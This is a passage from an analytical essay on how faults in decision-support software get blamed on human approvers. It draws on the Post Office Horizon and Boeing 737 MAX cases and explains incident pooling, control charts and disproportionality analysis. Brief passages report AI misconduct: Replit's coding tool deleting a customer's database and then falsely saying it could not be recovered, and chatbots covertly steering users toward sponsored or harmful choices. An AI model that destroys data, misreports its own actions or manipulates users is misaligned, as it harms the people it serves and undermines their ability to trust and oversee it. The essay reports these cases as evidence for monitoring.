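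Fujitsu had maintained that the Known Error Log contained nothing relevant. At an early hearing, the Post Office's barrister proposed as a compromise that the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, should inspect it. Coyne found it highly relevant, and it led him to the PEAKs. The Post Office then disclosed more than 218,000 of them. Fraser thought that the extent of the bugs would not have become known if the claimants had taken Fujitsu's word. About 5,000 more entries from the log came to light in October 2019, after the trial had ended, although Fujitsu had said that old versions no longer existed.

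Of the two experts, Coyne started from single incidents in Fujitsu's records, while Robert Worden, for the Post Office, started from the reliability of the system as a whole. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a postmaster was likelier to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a bug. Fraser rejected this. Overall reliability was the wrong thing to measure. With 14,000 branches balancing about 12 times a year, Horizon produced roughly 168,000 accounts annually, so a bug that falsified only one in 10,000 would still have produced about 17 false accounts a year. Postmasters under investigation were also not a random sample, because the Post Office had picked them out for having shortfalls. The relevant measure was how many of those shortfalls came from the software and how many from theft or mistakes.

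By the end of the trial, Worden accepted 11 bugs, and the Post Office no longer denied that Horizon had many. Fraser also relied on witnesses. One, a Mr Latif, had moved £2,000 between two terminals and seen it disappear from the system. The Post Office had trusted him to train other postmasters, but it said this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps. Evidence from Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, helped establish that Fujitsu could access branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had publicly denied. Fraser tested the witnesses' accounts and the experts' evidence separately and reached the same conclusion from each. He held that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was not robust, and that its successor was better but did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it.

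The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024. The government gave the public inquiry legal powers in June 2021, which allowed Williams to compel witnesses and documents. He could ask who had known about the faults Fraser had found in the software. Williams reports in his first volume that some Fujitsu employees knew before the national roll-out that Horizon could show false losses or gains, and that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams has left the supporting evidence to later volumes, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry says will appear together once the people he criticises have had a chance to respond. Rowe reports that the police are concentrating on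 15 suspects and that prosecutors may not receive the files until late 2027 or early 2028.

A version of Horizon is still in use. Fraser recorded that the experts agreed it was far more robust than earlier versions, but Williams now says their view may not be wholly justified, given later evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters.

### MCAS and its single sensor

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made its nose rise more easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor on the side of the aircraft indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS would push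 the nose down in normal flight, and would do so again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it.

Boeing's safety case depended on pilots recognising the movement as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already trained for, and cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) notes that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, about this. It also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most crews did not know the system existed.

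*Unsafe at any AUC* adds that Boeing, under business pressure, argued to regulators that the system had already proved itself on the KC-46, a military tanker. The tanker's version differed in important ways, and it compared readings from two sensors. Its good performance was therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform on the 737 MAX. A hospital faces the same problem when it buys a decision aid tested on another hospital's patients.

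### Lion Air and the FAA's estimate

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flying to Jakarta had a faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. The crew, with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. In the maintenance log they reported disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, but not the stall warning, which had sounded for most of the flight, or that they had switched off the motor. Engineers worked on the faults listed and returned the aircraft to service. The next morning, with a new crew, MCAS again pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

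Boeing and the FAA identified MCAS as a likely factor within days of the crash. In early November they sent airlines notices that repeated the runaway stabiliser procedure but did not name MCAS. When Indonesia's investigators published preliminary findings later that month, Boeing issued a statement pointing out that the earlier crew had used the procedure and that the investigators had not stated whether the second crew had. It also called the MAX as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. The comparison invited readers to blame the dead pilots, though Boeing did not openly accuse them.

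The comparison was also misleading. The earlier crew had a third person to help them, and neither crew had been told about MCAS. In their final report, in October 2019, the investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, information missing from the manual, a miscalibrated replacement sensor and the incomplete log entry. They also criticised the crew for poor coordination and the first officer for his difficulty with procedures he should have known.

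In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its service life without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it judged that the reminder to pilots reduced the risk enough for the months Boeing needed to rewrite the software. The House committee made the estimate public only a year later.

Even that figure assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. If predicted crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail, a failure rate of one in ten would have raised the estimate to about 150. The evidence available in December 2018 was one crew that had coped and one that had not. Two flights are far too few to measure a rate, but they gave no support to the 99 per cent assumption. The FAA was using the figure to decide whether people could safely board the aircraft that week.

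The new software was not ready on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its crew had followed the reminder and cut power to the stabiliser motor. At the speed they were flying, they could not move the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators later objected that the Ethiopian report did not adequately cover the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its excessive speed. China grounded the MAX the day after the crash, and other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite tracking and wreckage showed similarities between the two flights.

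### Who held the evidence

In both cases the warning signs were spread among people who did not share them.

| Case | Sign of a fault | Who held it | Why it stayed separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Complaints about unexplained shortfalls | Post Office helplines and managers | Staff treated each as a problem with one branch |
| Horizon | Known Error Log and PEAKs | Fujitsu | Postmasters and courts did not see them until the litigation |
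| Horizon | Full audit record of transactions | Fujitsu, which supplied it on request | The Post Office did not always ask, even when suspending a postmaster |
| 737 MAX | Slow reaction of a test pilot, 2012 | Boeing | Boeing did not tell the FAA |
| 737 MAX | MCAS activation on the flight before the Lion Air crash | The crew and, in part, Lion Air's engineers | The maintenance log left out the most important symptoms |
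| 737 MAX | Estimate of about 15 further crashes | FAA | It remained an internal document until December 2019 |

The audit record would have been the most useful evidence in many Horizon cases, because it preserved each transaction as the branch had entered it. Fujitsu could charge for retrieving it, and the Post Office often relied instead on a summary database that Fraser found had sometimes been wrong. He called the need to consult the audit data "obvious common sense". The Post Office could also have sorted the complaints by transaction type, a kind of comparison that methods for combining incidents carry out systematically.

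The 737 MAX's fault became undeniable less than five months after the first crash, while Horizon's took about 20 years. A crash is public, and international rules require an investigation independent of the airline. Investigators also had flight recorders, which stored the sensor's false reading alongside the pilots' attempts to correct it. No independent body investigated a £2,000 shortfall in a village post office. The accused postmaster had to find the evidence, and most of it came out only when 555 claimants sued together. Wrong recommendations from a benefits or lending tool would usually resemble the Horizon shortfalls, since each would harm one household without a public accident to investigate.

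### How much was due to blame

Blame played a large part in the Horizon case, mainly because it determined how the Post Office handled complaints. Once the Post Office blamed a postmaster for a shortfall, its staff investigated the postmaster and had little reason to request audit data. Postmasters who expected to be accused also had a reason to cover shortfalls quietly, a problem that arises wherever reporting an incident can lead to punishment.

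Concealment mattered more once a case reached court. Defence lawyers who had seen Fujitsu's records could have challenged the presumption that Horizon worked, however firmly the Post Office believed that subpostmasters had stolen money. Blame and concealment probably reinforced each other, because each new conviction made it more embarrassing to admit that the software had faults. Some of the people involved may have sincerely trusted Horizon. Fraser described the Post Office's attitude as "institutional obstinacy", which could be true even if some of them were not lying. Only Williams's remaining volumes are likely to settle how many people knew what.

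Money was a smaller and less certain factor. Minutes of a meeting of Post Office executives recorded their view that Fujitsu saw the contract as a "cash cow", and Fraser thought the Post Office might have been reluctant to request audit data because it wanted to limit the contract's cost. He made no finding on whether Fujitsu was entitled to charge for the data. Weak oversight was a more basic problem. In England and Wales the Post Office was the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor in the same cases, so it could bring charges without persuading anyone independent.

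Criticism of the Lion Air crew had less effect in the MAX case, because Boeing and the FAA already knew about MCAS. Blaming the pilots did not hide the fault from those who could fix it, so step 3 fails. Step 4 holds for about four months, mostly for other reasons. The House committee's staff, writing for its Democratic majority, blamed production pressure, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment at Boeing, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Boeing had a commercial reason to hide MCAS, because airlines did not want to put their pilots through simulator training for the new model. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived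 the FAA about MCAS.

The decision to keep the MAX flying rested partly on the belief that a competent pilot would have coped. Boeing relied on this belief when it designed MCAS, and the FAA relied on it again in its estimate after the first crash. In both cases, people who knew that the software could fail were predicting how future crews would respond. Organisations can make the same mistake with a decision aid if they know it has faults but keep using it because an approver is there to catch the errors.

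## Finding a shared cause across many incidents

An invented example with round numbers shows how easily a common fault can go unnoticed when each incident has its own file, as claimed in step 3. It also shows which entries in those files would reveal the fault.

Errors are independent when one approver's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A shared cause is one fault that produces many incidents, which look unrelated when examined one at a time. Incidents caused by careless approvers cluster around those approvers across all kinds of case, while incidents caused by a fault in the aid cluster in the cases it handles badly, across all approvers. Investigators can see these patterns only by pooling incidents, which means analysing them together across approvers, sites and dates, sorted by what the machine did.

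### A fault in one type of case

Suppose that 400 approvers each handle 250 recommendations a month, 100,000 in total, and that one in 1,000 leads to harm. That makes 100 incidents a month, or one every four months for the average approver. Then a model update raises the harm rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent in one type of case, such as appeals that depend on a medical certificate, which makes up 5 per cent of the work.

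| Incidents expected in a month | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| A team of 20 | 5 | 7.25 |
| All 400 approvers | 100 | 145 |
| The affected type of case | 5 | 50 |
| All other cases | 95 | 95 |

No approver could notice the change. A team leader would see about seven incidents a month instead of five, which is also hard to notice because, when the average is five, seven or more occur by chance in 24 per cent of months. This figure comes from the Poisson distribution for counts of rare, independent events, in which the chance of exactly k events is e^(−m) × m^k / k! when the average is m.

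The head of the department would see 145 incidents instead of 100. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, here 10, so 145 is 4.5 standard deviations above the average. Something has clearly changed, but the total doesn't show what. If every file reads "approver did not check the draft", the obvious conclusion is that the staff have become careless.

Even if all 400 approvers were equally careful, chance alone would give about 21 of them two or more incidents that month, up from about 11 before the update. Sorting the files by approver would therefore make those 21 seem careless. A manager could retrain them, but most of the incidents happened to other people, and the fault would still cause 45 extra incidents a month.

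Sorting the same files by type of case shows 50 incidents for the affected type, while sorting them by team shows seven for the team of 20. The type and the team each account for 5,000 cases a month and each had five incidents before the update, so the difference comes entirely from how the files are sorted.

Adding the model version shows that the rise began with the update. The timing might still be a coincidence, since a new law or a redesigned form could have arrived in the same week. An organisation can guard against this by giving the update to half its approvers first. If the update caused the rise, the affected type would produce about 25 incidents in that half and 2.5 in the other during the same month, under the same law.

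### Missing reports and missing fields

Few organisations hear about every incident, in large part because people fear punishment. If approvers reported only 30 per cent of incidents, the affected type would still show 15 reports in a month instead of the usual 1.5, which would happen by chance less than once in ten billion months. Total reports would rise from 30 to about 44, an increase of only 2.5 standard deviations, so a cautious manager looking only at the total might wait another month.

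In general, let N be the usual number of incidents a month, s the faulty type's share of the cases, k the factor by which its harm rate rises, and r the share of incidents that people report. If every incident is reported but case types are not recorded, the total rises by s(k − 1)√N standard deviations. If case types are recorded but only a share r of incidents is reported, the count for the faulty type rises by (k − 1)√(rsN) standard deviations. The second figure is larger whenever r is greater than s. In the example the two figures are 4.5 and 11, so a file that records the case type but misses 70 per cent of incidents is better evidence of the fault than a complete file without case types.

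The formula is unreliable when the expected counts are very small. Suppose the faulty type makes up only 0.5 per cent of the work. It then causes five harms a month instead of 0.5, and people report 1.5 of them instead of 0.15. More than half of all months would have one report or none. Over six months there would be about nine reports, compared with 0.9 without the fault. Chance alone would produce that many about once in two million such periods. By then the fault would have harmed about 27 people beyond the usual three. If every harm were reported, the same evidence would have taken less than two months to collect.

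A missing field therefore matters more than missing reports when the faulty type is common enough to produce several reports a month, even if most incidents go unreported. For rarer types, the organisation needs both the field and enough reports. Without the field, the total would rise from 100 to 104.5 and nobody would ever find the fault, while having the field but few reports would mean finding it late.

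Pooling reports across organisations shortens the time needed to find a shared fault. Ten organisations of this size using the same aid would together have 15 reports of the rare type in one month, compared with the usual 1.5. Many organisations may well share the same faults, since Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80 per cent of deployments depend on three providers of AI models. They want insurers to build a shared incident database, and they cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled American malpractice claims and used them to develop practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that organisations using health AI keep their data in separate stores, which limits such monitoring.

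Existing reports often lack basic fields. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports about AI devices in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. None gave the location of the event, and 32 per cent had no date. An analyst needs at least a date to work out which version of a model was running, and these change. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9 per cent of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that researchers who search regulators' databases must also find the AI devices by hand, because medical device codes do not distinguish them.

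The FDA reports also contain some evidence against step 2. About 91 per cent of them are labelled "malfunction", but Babic and colleagues found that many described a mistake by a technician, analyst or user, such as a man who tested his blood sugar with an expired strip. However, some of the findings of human error came from manufacturers, who have a reason to prefer that explanation.

### Control charts

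An organisation that records the right fields still has to decide when a rise in incidents deserves an investigation. A control chart plots a rate over time between limits that the rate would seldom cross by chance. *The I′-chart* explains that the method separates "common cause" variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, from "special cause" variation, which signals that the process has changed. The terms are confusing here because a fault shared by many incidents would appear on the chart as special cause variation.

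The simplest version for events that either happen or don't is the p-chart. If the usual rate is p and there are n cases in each period, the limits are p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n). With a rate of 0.1 per cent and 5,000 cases, the upper limit is about 0.23 per cent, or 12 incidents. The team's seven incidents would fall below that limit, and the affected type's 50 would be far above it. Most users add rules to detect smaller, lasting changes, such as flagging eight points in a row above the usual rate.

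A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates a running score after every case. The score rises with each harm, falls slightly with each harmless case and never goes below zero. If the usual rate is 0.1 per cent and the aim is to detect a doubling of the odds, each harm adds about 0.69 and each harmless case subtracts 0.001. In ordinary months the score stays near zero. After the update, about six harms in the affected type would push it past 3.5, a typical limit for rare events, so the alarm could come within days if the harms were discovered immediately.

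Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, compared how many patients each type of chart needs to detect a rise in the event rate. They set the charts to give a false alarm about once in 14,000 patients when the usual rate was 1 per cent. When the rate rose to 3 per cent, the CUSUM took 320 patients on average to detect it and the p-chart took 600. Faster detection brings more false alarms. Plotting the p-chart every 30 patients instead of every 200 cut the delay from 600 patients to 150, but gave a false alarm every 840 patients. They also cite a review of 1,488 charts used by 30 English hospital boards, in which only 6 per cent of the charts had limits to show the effect of chance.

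Finding a rise in infections does not ensure that anyone corrects it. Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2021), in *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections*, ran a trial in 29 American hospitals covering 237,704 operations. Control charts identified 104 increases in infection rates that needed formal investigation, while the usual surveillance led to 25 investigations. The charts did not reduce infections, which occurred in 0.87 per 100 operations with them and 0.79 without, a difference that chance could explain.

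*Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020) reports a better result from 40 French surgical departments with 155,362 patients. Major complications and deaths fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the departments with charts, or one event prevented for every 114 patients. In each of those departments, a surgeon and a colleague led regular meetings about the charts, kept a log of changes and drew up an improvement plan. The departments that did this most thoroughly improved most. Approvers cannot retrain a model the way surgeons can change how they operate, so a chart of a decision aid's errors would have to go to the people who maintain the aid.

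### Disproportionality ratios

A control chart requires the total number of cases. Drug regulators usually don't have that number, because doctors and patients report suspected side effects but nobody counts everyone who took the drug. Regulators therefore use disproportionality analysis to check whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all others.

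The same calculation works for a decision aid if the model version replaces the drug and the case type replaces the side effect. Here are the numbers from the example, with one month on each version and every incident reported.

| | Affected type | Other types |
|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 50 | b = 95 |
| Old version | c = 5 | d = 95 |

The proportional reporting ratio is [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)], which gives 34.5 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 6.9. The reporting odds ratio is (a × d)/(b × c), which gives 10, the factor by which the harm rate rose. *Orlistat-Associated Gastrointestinal, Hepatobiliary, Pancreatic, and Anorectal Safety Signals*, a 2026 study of a weight-loss drug, calculates the margin of error by multiplying and dividing the odds ratio by e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)), which gives a range of 3.8 to 26 here. Analysts commonly treat a result as a signal when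 the lower end of this range exceeds 1 and there are at least three reports, a rule given in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*.

If approvers report only 30 per cent of incidents of every type, all four numbers shrink by the same proportion and the odds ratio is still 10, although its margin of error widens. But the method cannot detect a fault that affects every case alike. If the update had multiplied harm by ten in all types, the affected type would still make up 5 per cent of the reports and both ratios would be 1. A control chart of the total would show the tenfold rise, so an organisation needs both methods.

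### False alarms

An analyst who doesn't know where the fault is has to search every category, and some sound ones will look faulty by chance. If each type of case makes up 0.5 per cent of the work, there are 200 types. With 30 per cent reporting, a sound type has two or more reports in about one month in 100. An analyst who investigated every type with two or more reports would pursue about two sound types a month, and would catch the faulty one in only 44 per cent of months. Waiting for five reports in six months would reduce the false alarms to about one a year and catch the faulty type 95 per cent of the time, but only after half a year of harm. Adding sites, versions and age groups multiplies both the categories and the false alarms.

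Drug regulators accept many false alarms. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential safety signals in detail during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 validated by the agency and 27 by member states. The agency validated about one signal for every 36 it reviewed, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same signals.

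Some researchers try to reduce the number of false signals by requiring several methods to agree. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* accepts a signal only if four calculations all pass their thresholds. Since all four use the same reports, they are less independent than they seem. Testing the suspected type on the next month's incidents is a stronger check, because a chance cluster will usually disappear while a fault in the model will persist.

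### Logging four medical systems

Automatic records could supply many of the missing fields. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) designed MedLog, a standard that creates a record each time a model runs, and tried it on four systems in use in hospitals. Each record has nine fields, including the model's version, the user, the inputs, the output, the patient's outcome and any user feedback.

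| Site | Purpose of the system | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warn of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predict worsening tetanus from wearable sensors | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extract data for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predict missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

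In Bern the log exposed a fault that bedside staff could not have seen. The model's risk estimate fell as a patient's last laboratory results got older. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average estimate was 0.18 when the results were less than two hours old and 0.01 when they were more than 22 hours old. A doctor would take a falling estimate as good news. The developers had foreseen the effect, but it appeared minor in an earlier test because they had left out the moments when key measurements were missing. If a patient had died after a low estimate, the file could easily have read "doctor did not act on signs of decline".

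The New York model predicted that 31.7 per cent of evening patients would miss their appointments, and 58.5 per cent did. Only 2,122 predictions, or 0.07 per cent of the total, were for evening appointments, so the overall figures would not have revealed that there were roughly 570 more missed appointments than predicted. Women's health made up 42.2 per cent of evening appointments and 5.9 per cent at other times, so the model had probably learned from a different kind of patient. This would be a problem for any clinic that used the predictions to decide whom to phone.

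The Bern log also produced a probable false alarm. Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart with a limit of 0.225 to track how much better the model predicted circulatory failure in men than in women. The CUSUM score reached 0.231 in February 2026 and then fell back. They attribute the peak to the small number of patients in each 18-day period.

MedLog's designers ran these trials themselves and did not test whether patients did better where a log existed. The trials did lead to one correction. Staff in Bern had complained about alarms straight after admission, and the log showed that 16.5 per cent of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors are at the bedside anyway. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians.

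Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that such logs must be made while the system runs, because an AI system can give a false account of its actions afterwards. They describe Replit's coding tool, which deleted a customer's database and then wrongly told him he could not recover the data.

### What incident counts leave out

Even a complete file of incidents covers only the errors that approvers missed. If w is the share of recommendations that are wrong and c is the share of those that approvers catch, the harm rate is w(1 − c). A harm rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and approvers catch none of the errors, or that one in 100 is wrong and they catch 90 per cent.

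If the aid gets worse, so that w rises from 1 to 2 per cent, and the approvers become warier, so that c rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the organisation will still have 100 incidents a month, but overrides of wrong recommendations will rise from 900 a month to 1,900. If nobody records overrides, the approvers' extra work will make the aid look as reliable as before. Medsker and Virmani make a similar point about moral crumple zones, where the people blamed for a system's failures also do unnoticed work to prevent them, and the system gets the credit for that work.

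*From model failure to system harm* cites a review of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, in which 4 per cent described near misses and 16 per cent described actual harm. If clinicians catch most errors, near misses should greatly outnumber harms, so most near misses probably go unreported.

A log of overrides needs to include the outcome of each one, because approvers also override good advice. In Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians commented on 1,105 of the 3,406 records as they worked. For one patient, Noori and colleagues found five alerts that the clinician had dismissed or doubted, all within six hours of the patient's progression to the most severe stage of tetanus. They also found 20 false alarms at other times.

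Staff turnover can mislead in the other direction. If the aid is wrong in 1,000 cases a month and experienced approvers leave, so that the share of errors caught falls from 90 to 80 per cent, monthly incidents double from 100 to 200 although the aid has not changed. The files would correctly record that newcomers had most of the extra incidents, but not that the aid had been making the same number of errors all along.

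Sometimes nobody learns that a decision was wrong. A claimant who loses benefits may not appeal, and a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Babic and colleagues compare this to predicting crime, where researchers can observe arrests but not offences. They add that doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it without reporting a malfunction. Some faults cannot be detected from a single case. If a device gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of a disease that only 30 of them have, it is badly wrong, but nobody could prove that from one patient's result.

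### Checks that do not wait for harm

An organisation can avoid relying on reports by seeding cases whose answers it already knows. Running these cases through the aid without approvers costs little. In the earlier example, if approvers catch 90 per cent of wrong drafts, a harm rate of 1 per cent in the affected type means that 10 per cent of its drafts are wrong. A set of 100 seeded cases of that type would then produce about ten wrong drafts after the update instead of one, and the organisation could run them before any real claimant received a decision.

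An organisation can measure c, the share of wrong drafts its approvers catch, by placing deliberately wrong drafts in their queue. If they caught 90 out of 100, the estimate of c would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. The organisation could then see the effect of turnover before incidents doubled. This takes staff time, and somebody must remove each planted case before it leads to action. The organisation should also tell the approvers about the planted cases and promise not to punish them for the results, or they may suspect that every odd draft is a test. The main weakness is that test writers include only the faults they can imagine, and the earlier test of the Bern model left out the cases that mattered.

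Having people decide a random share of real cases without advice does not depend on anyone's imagination. The idea comes from medical risk scores, which can make themselves less accurate. When a high score leads a doctor to treat a patient and the treatment prevents the illness, the patient's record looks like that of someone at low risk. A model retrained on such records will underestimate the danger. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes keeping a "hold-out" group whose doctors see no score. The group must be large enough to give accurate results, but no larger than necessary, because its patients go without the score's benefit.

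In the example, a 2 per cent share would be 2,000 cases a month, including 100 of the affected type. That is too few to measure harm, because even a 1 per cent rate would produce only one incident. It would work better to have the aid write a draft that the approver does not see, and then to compare the two decisions. If approvers working alone normally agreed with the drafts, disagreements in the affected type would rise from about one in 100 cases to about ten. Where competent people often disagree, the comparison needs more cases and an independent reviewer to judge which decision was right. Investigators can also use these cases to estimate directly what approvers would have decided without the recommendation, which they need to do before calling an error machine-originated.

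Withholding advice that might help someone needs a justification. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a hold-out group without consent can be acceptable if the predicted outcome would not cause immediate serious harm and the patients are not in a vulnerable position. It suggests assigning patients by group, such as by clinic, so that everyone in a group gets the same care. Asking for volunteers avoids some ethical problems, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a score based on them could mislead doctors about everyone else. The paper adds that the more dangerous it is to go without a score, the more dangerous it generally is to rely on a wrong one. Withholding advice is easier to justify in benefit appeals, because a claimant whose referee works without a draft gets the same hearing that every claimant had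 before the tool existed.

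## Errors that favour one outcome

Appeals that referees decide without a draft show how often referees err unaided and which outcome their errors favour. The direction of errors matters for step 5 of the argument, which is that an aid whose errors favour one outcome could benefit when approvers take the blame for those errors.

Errors can fall mostly on one side without being directional. If a drafting tool gets 3 per cent of appeals wrong, whether or not the claimant deserves to win, and 1,500 of 2,000 claimants deserve to win, it will wrongly refuse 45 people and wrongly pay 15. Three-quarters of its errors are refusals, but its error rate is the same for both groups. If only 1,000 of the 2,000 deserved to win, the same 45 refusals and 15 payments would be directional, because the tool would be wrong about 4.5 per cent of deserving claimants and 1.5 per cent of the others.

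### Influence without a false statement

An aid can push a decision one way even if every sentence in its draft is true, as with the missing medical certificate. The options it lists, their order, the wording and the default can have a similar effect.

*Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) tested how the list of possible answers affects language models' advice on opioid doses for invented patients. Adding two answers, "Medium (2 weeks)" and "None of the above", to the same cases lowered the accuracy of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, by 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. The position of the middle option also affected how often the models chose it. Whoever writes the list can therefore change the advice before an approver sees it.

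The wording of a question can also change a model's advice. A doctor can describe the same operation as one that 90 patients in 100 survive or one that kills 10 in 100. When *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) put questions to seven models in both forms, the category of recommendation changed in 32.4 per cent of the matched groups, though the models seldom switched from a plain yes to a plain no. An approver who saw only one version would have no reason to suspect that the other would have produced different advice.

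A decision aid can favour inaction. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. It cites an earlier study that found the bias to be stronger in language models than in people, although that study used only 13 pairs of scenarios and a few families of models. Where doing nothing leaves a claimant unpaid, an aid with this bias would lean towards refusal even if nobody had chosen that.

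The order in which an aid lists options seems to matter less than whether it promotes one of them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books picked one to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time when a search page listed those books near the top, and 26.8 per cent of the time when a chatbot showed them first with neutral descriptions. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2 per cent. When they also told it to hide that it was doing so, the figure was 40.7 per cent, and only 14.6 per cent of participants reported noticing any bias. The choice of a free e-book has low stakes, though, and people may be easier to sway about a novel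 than about a stranger's income.

### How closely people follow one-sided advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to the work of an approver. Each of 528 Americans received a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally well qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants made their first choice without advice, and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was either even-handed or biased. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

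| The system's recommendations | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Even-handed | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 25% |
| Only other candidates | 9% |

Participants followed the system's bias whichever group it favoured. Even those who thought its advice was poor were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates for these jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates.

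A useful side effect of the design is that anyone who picked three of the four good candidates had to choose two from one group and one from the other, so every such shortlist was lopsided but defensible. An investigator who examined only one shortlist would find nothing that needed explaining. The bias appears only when someone compares many shortlists and knows what the system had recommended.

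These were paid online participants, most with little or no experience of hiring, and the CVs were invented. Professionals may do better when they have time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters, an AI matching system and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' own lists were fairer to men and women than the system's, and more deliberation made them even fairer.

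Training also helps, at least in a small study. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of correct treatment decisions fell from 77.3 to 45.3 per cent among junior residents, but only from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent among senior residents. The juniors erred in the same direction as the estimates, missing cancers when the estimates were too low and making wrong decisions about harmless lumps when they were too high.

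An adviser with a hidden aim can have a similar effect without losing people's trust. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss invented dilemmas with a chatbot. In the emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, participants moved to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases when the chatbot had a hidden aim and 12.8 per cent when it did not. Yet 86.4 per cent of those who used the manipulative chatbot found it helpful. The paper gives two different sets of figures for its financial dilemmas, but in both sets the harmful choice was much more common with the manipulative chatbot.

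Some evidence points the other way. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. People probably have firmer views about their own money than a referee who decides dozens of appeals a week has about any one of them.

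### Four sources of the same lean

If a benefits office wrongly refused 45 people, and each file read "referee did not review all documents", at least four different faults could have produced the refusals.

| Source | How it could lead to wrongful refusals | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | The software drops scanned attachments, and claimants send more scans than employers do | Repairing the code |
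| A poorly chosen target | Developers reward drafts that close cases quickly, and refusing for lack of evidence is quicker than asking for it | Choosing a better target |
| A habit learned from approval | Referees overlook wrongful refusals more often than wrongful payments, and the tool learns from what they sign | Checking the training examples independently |
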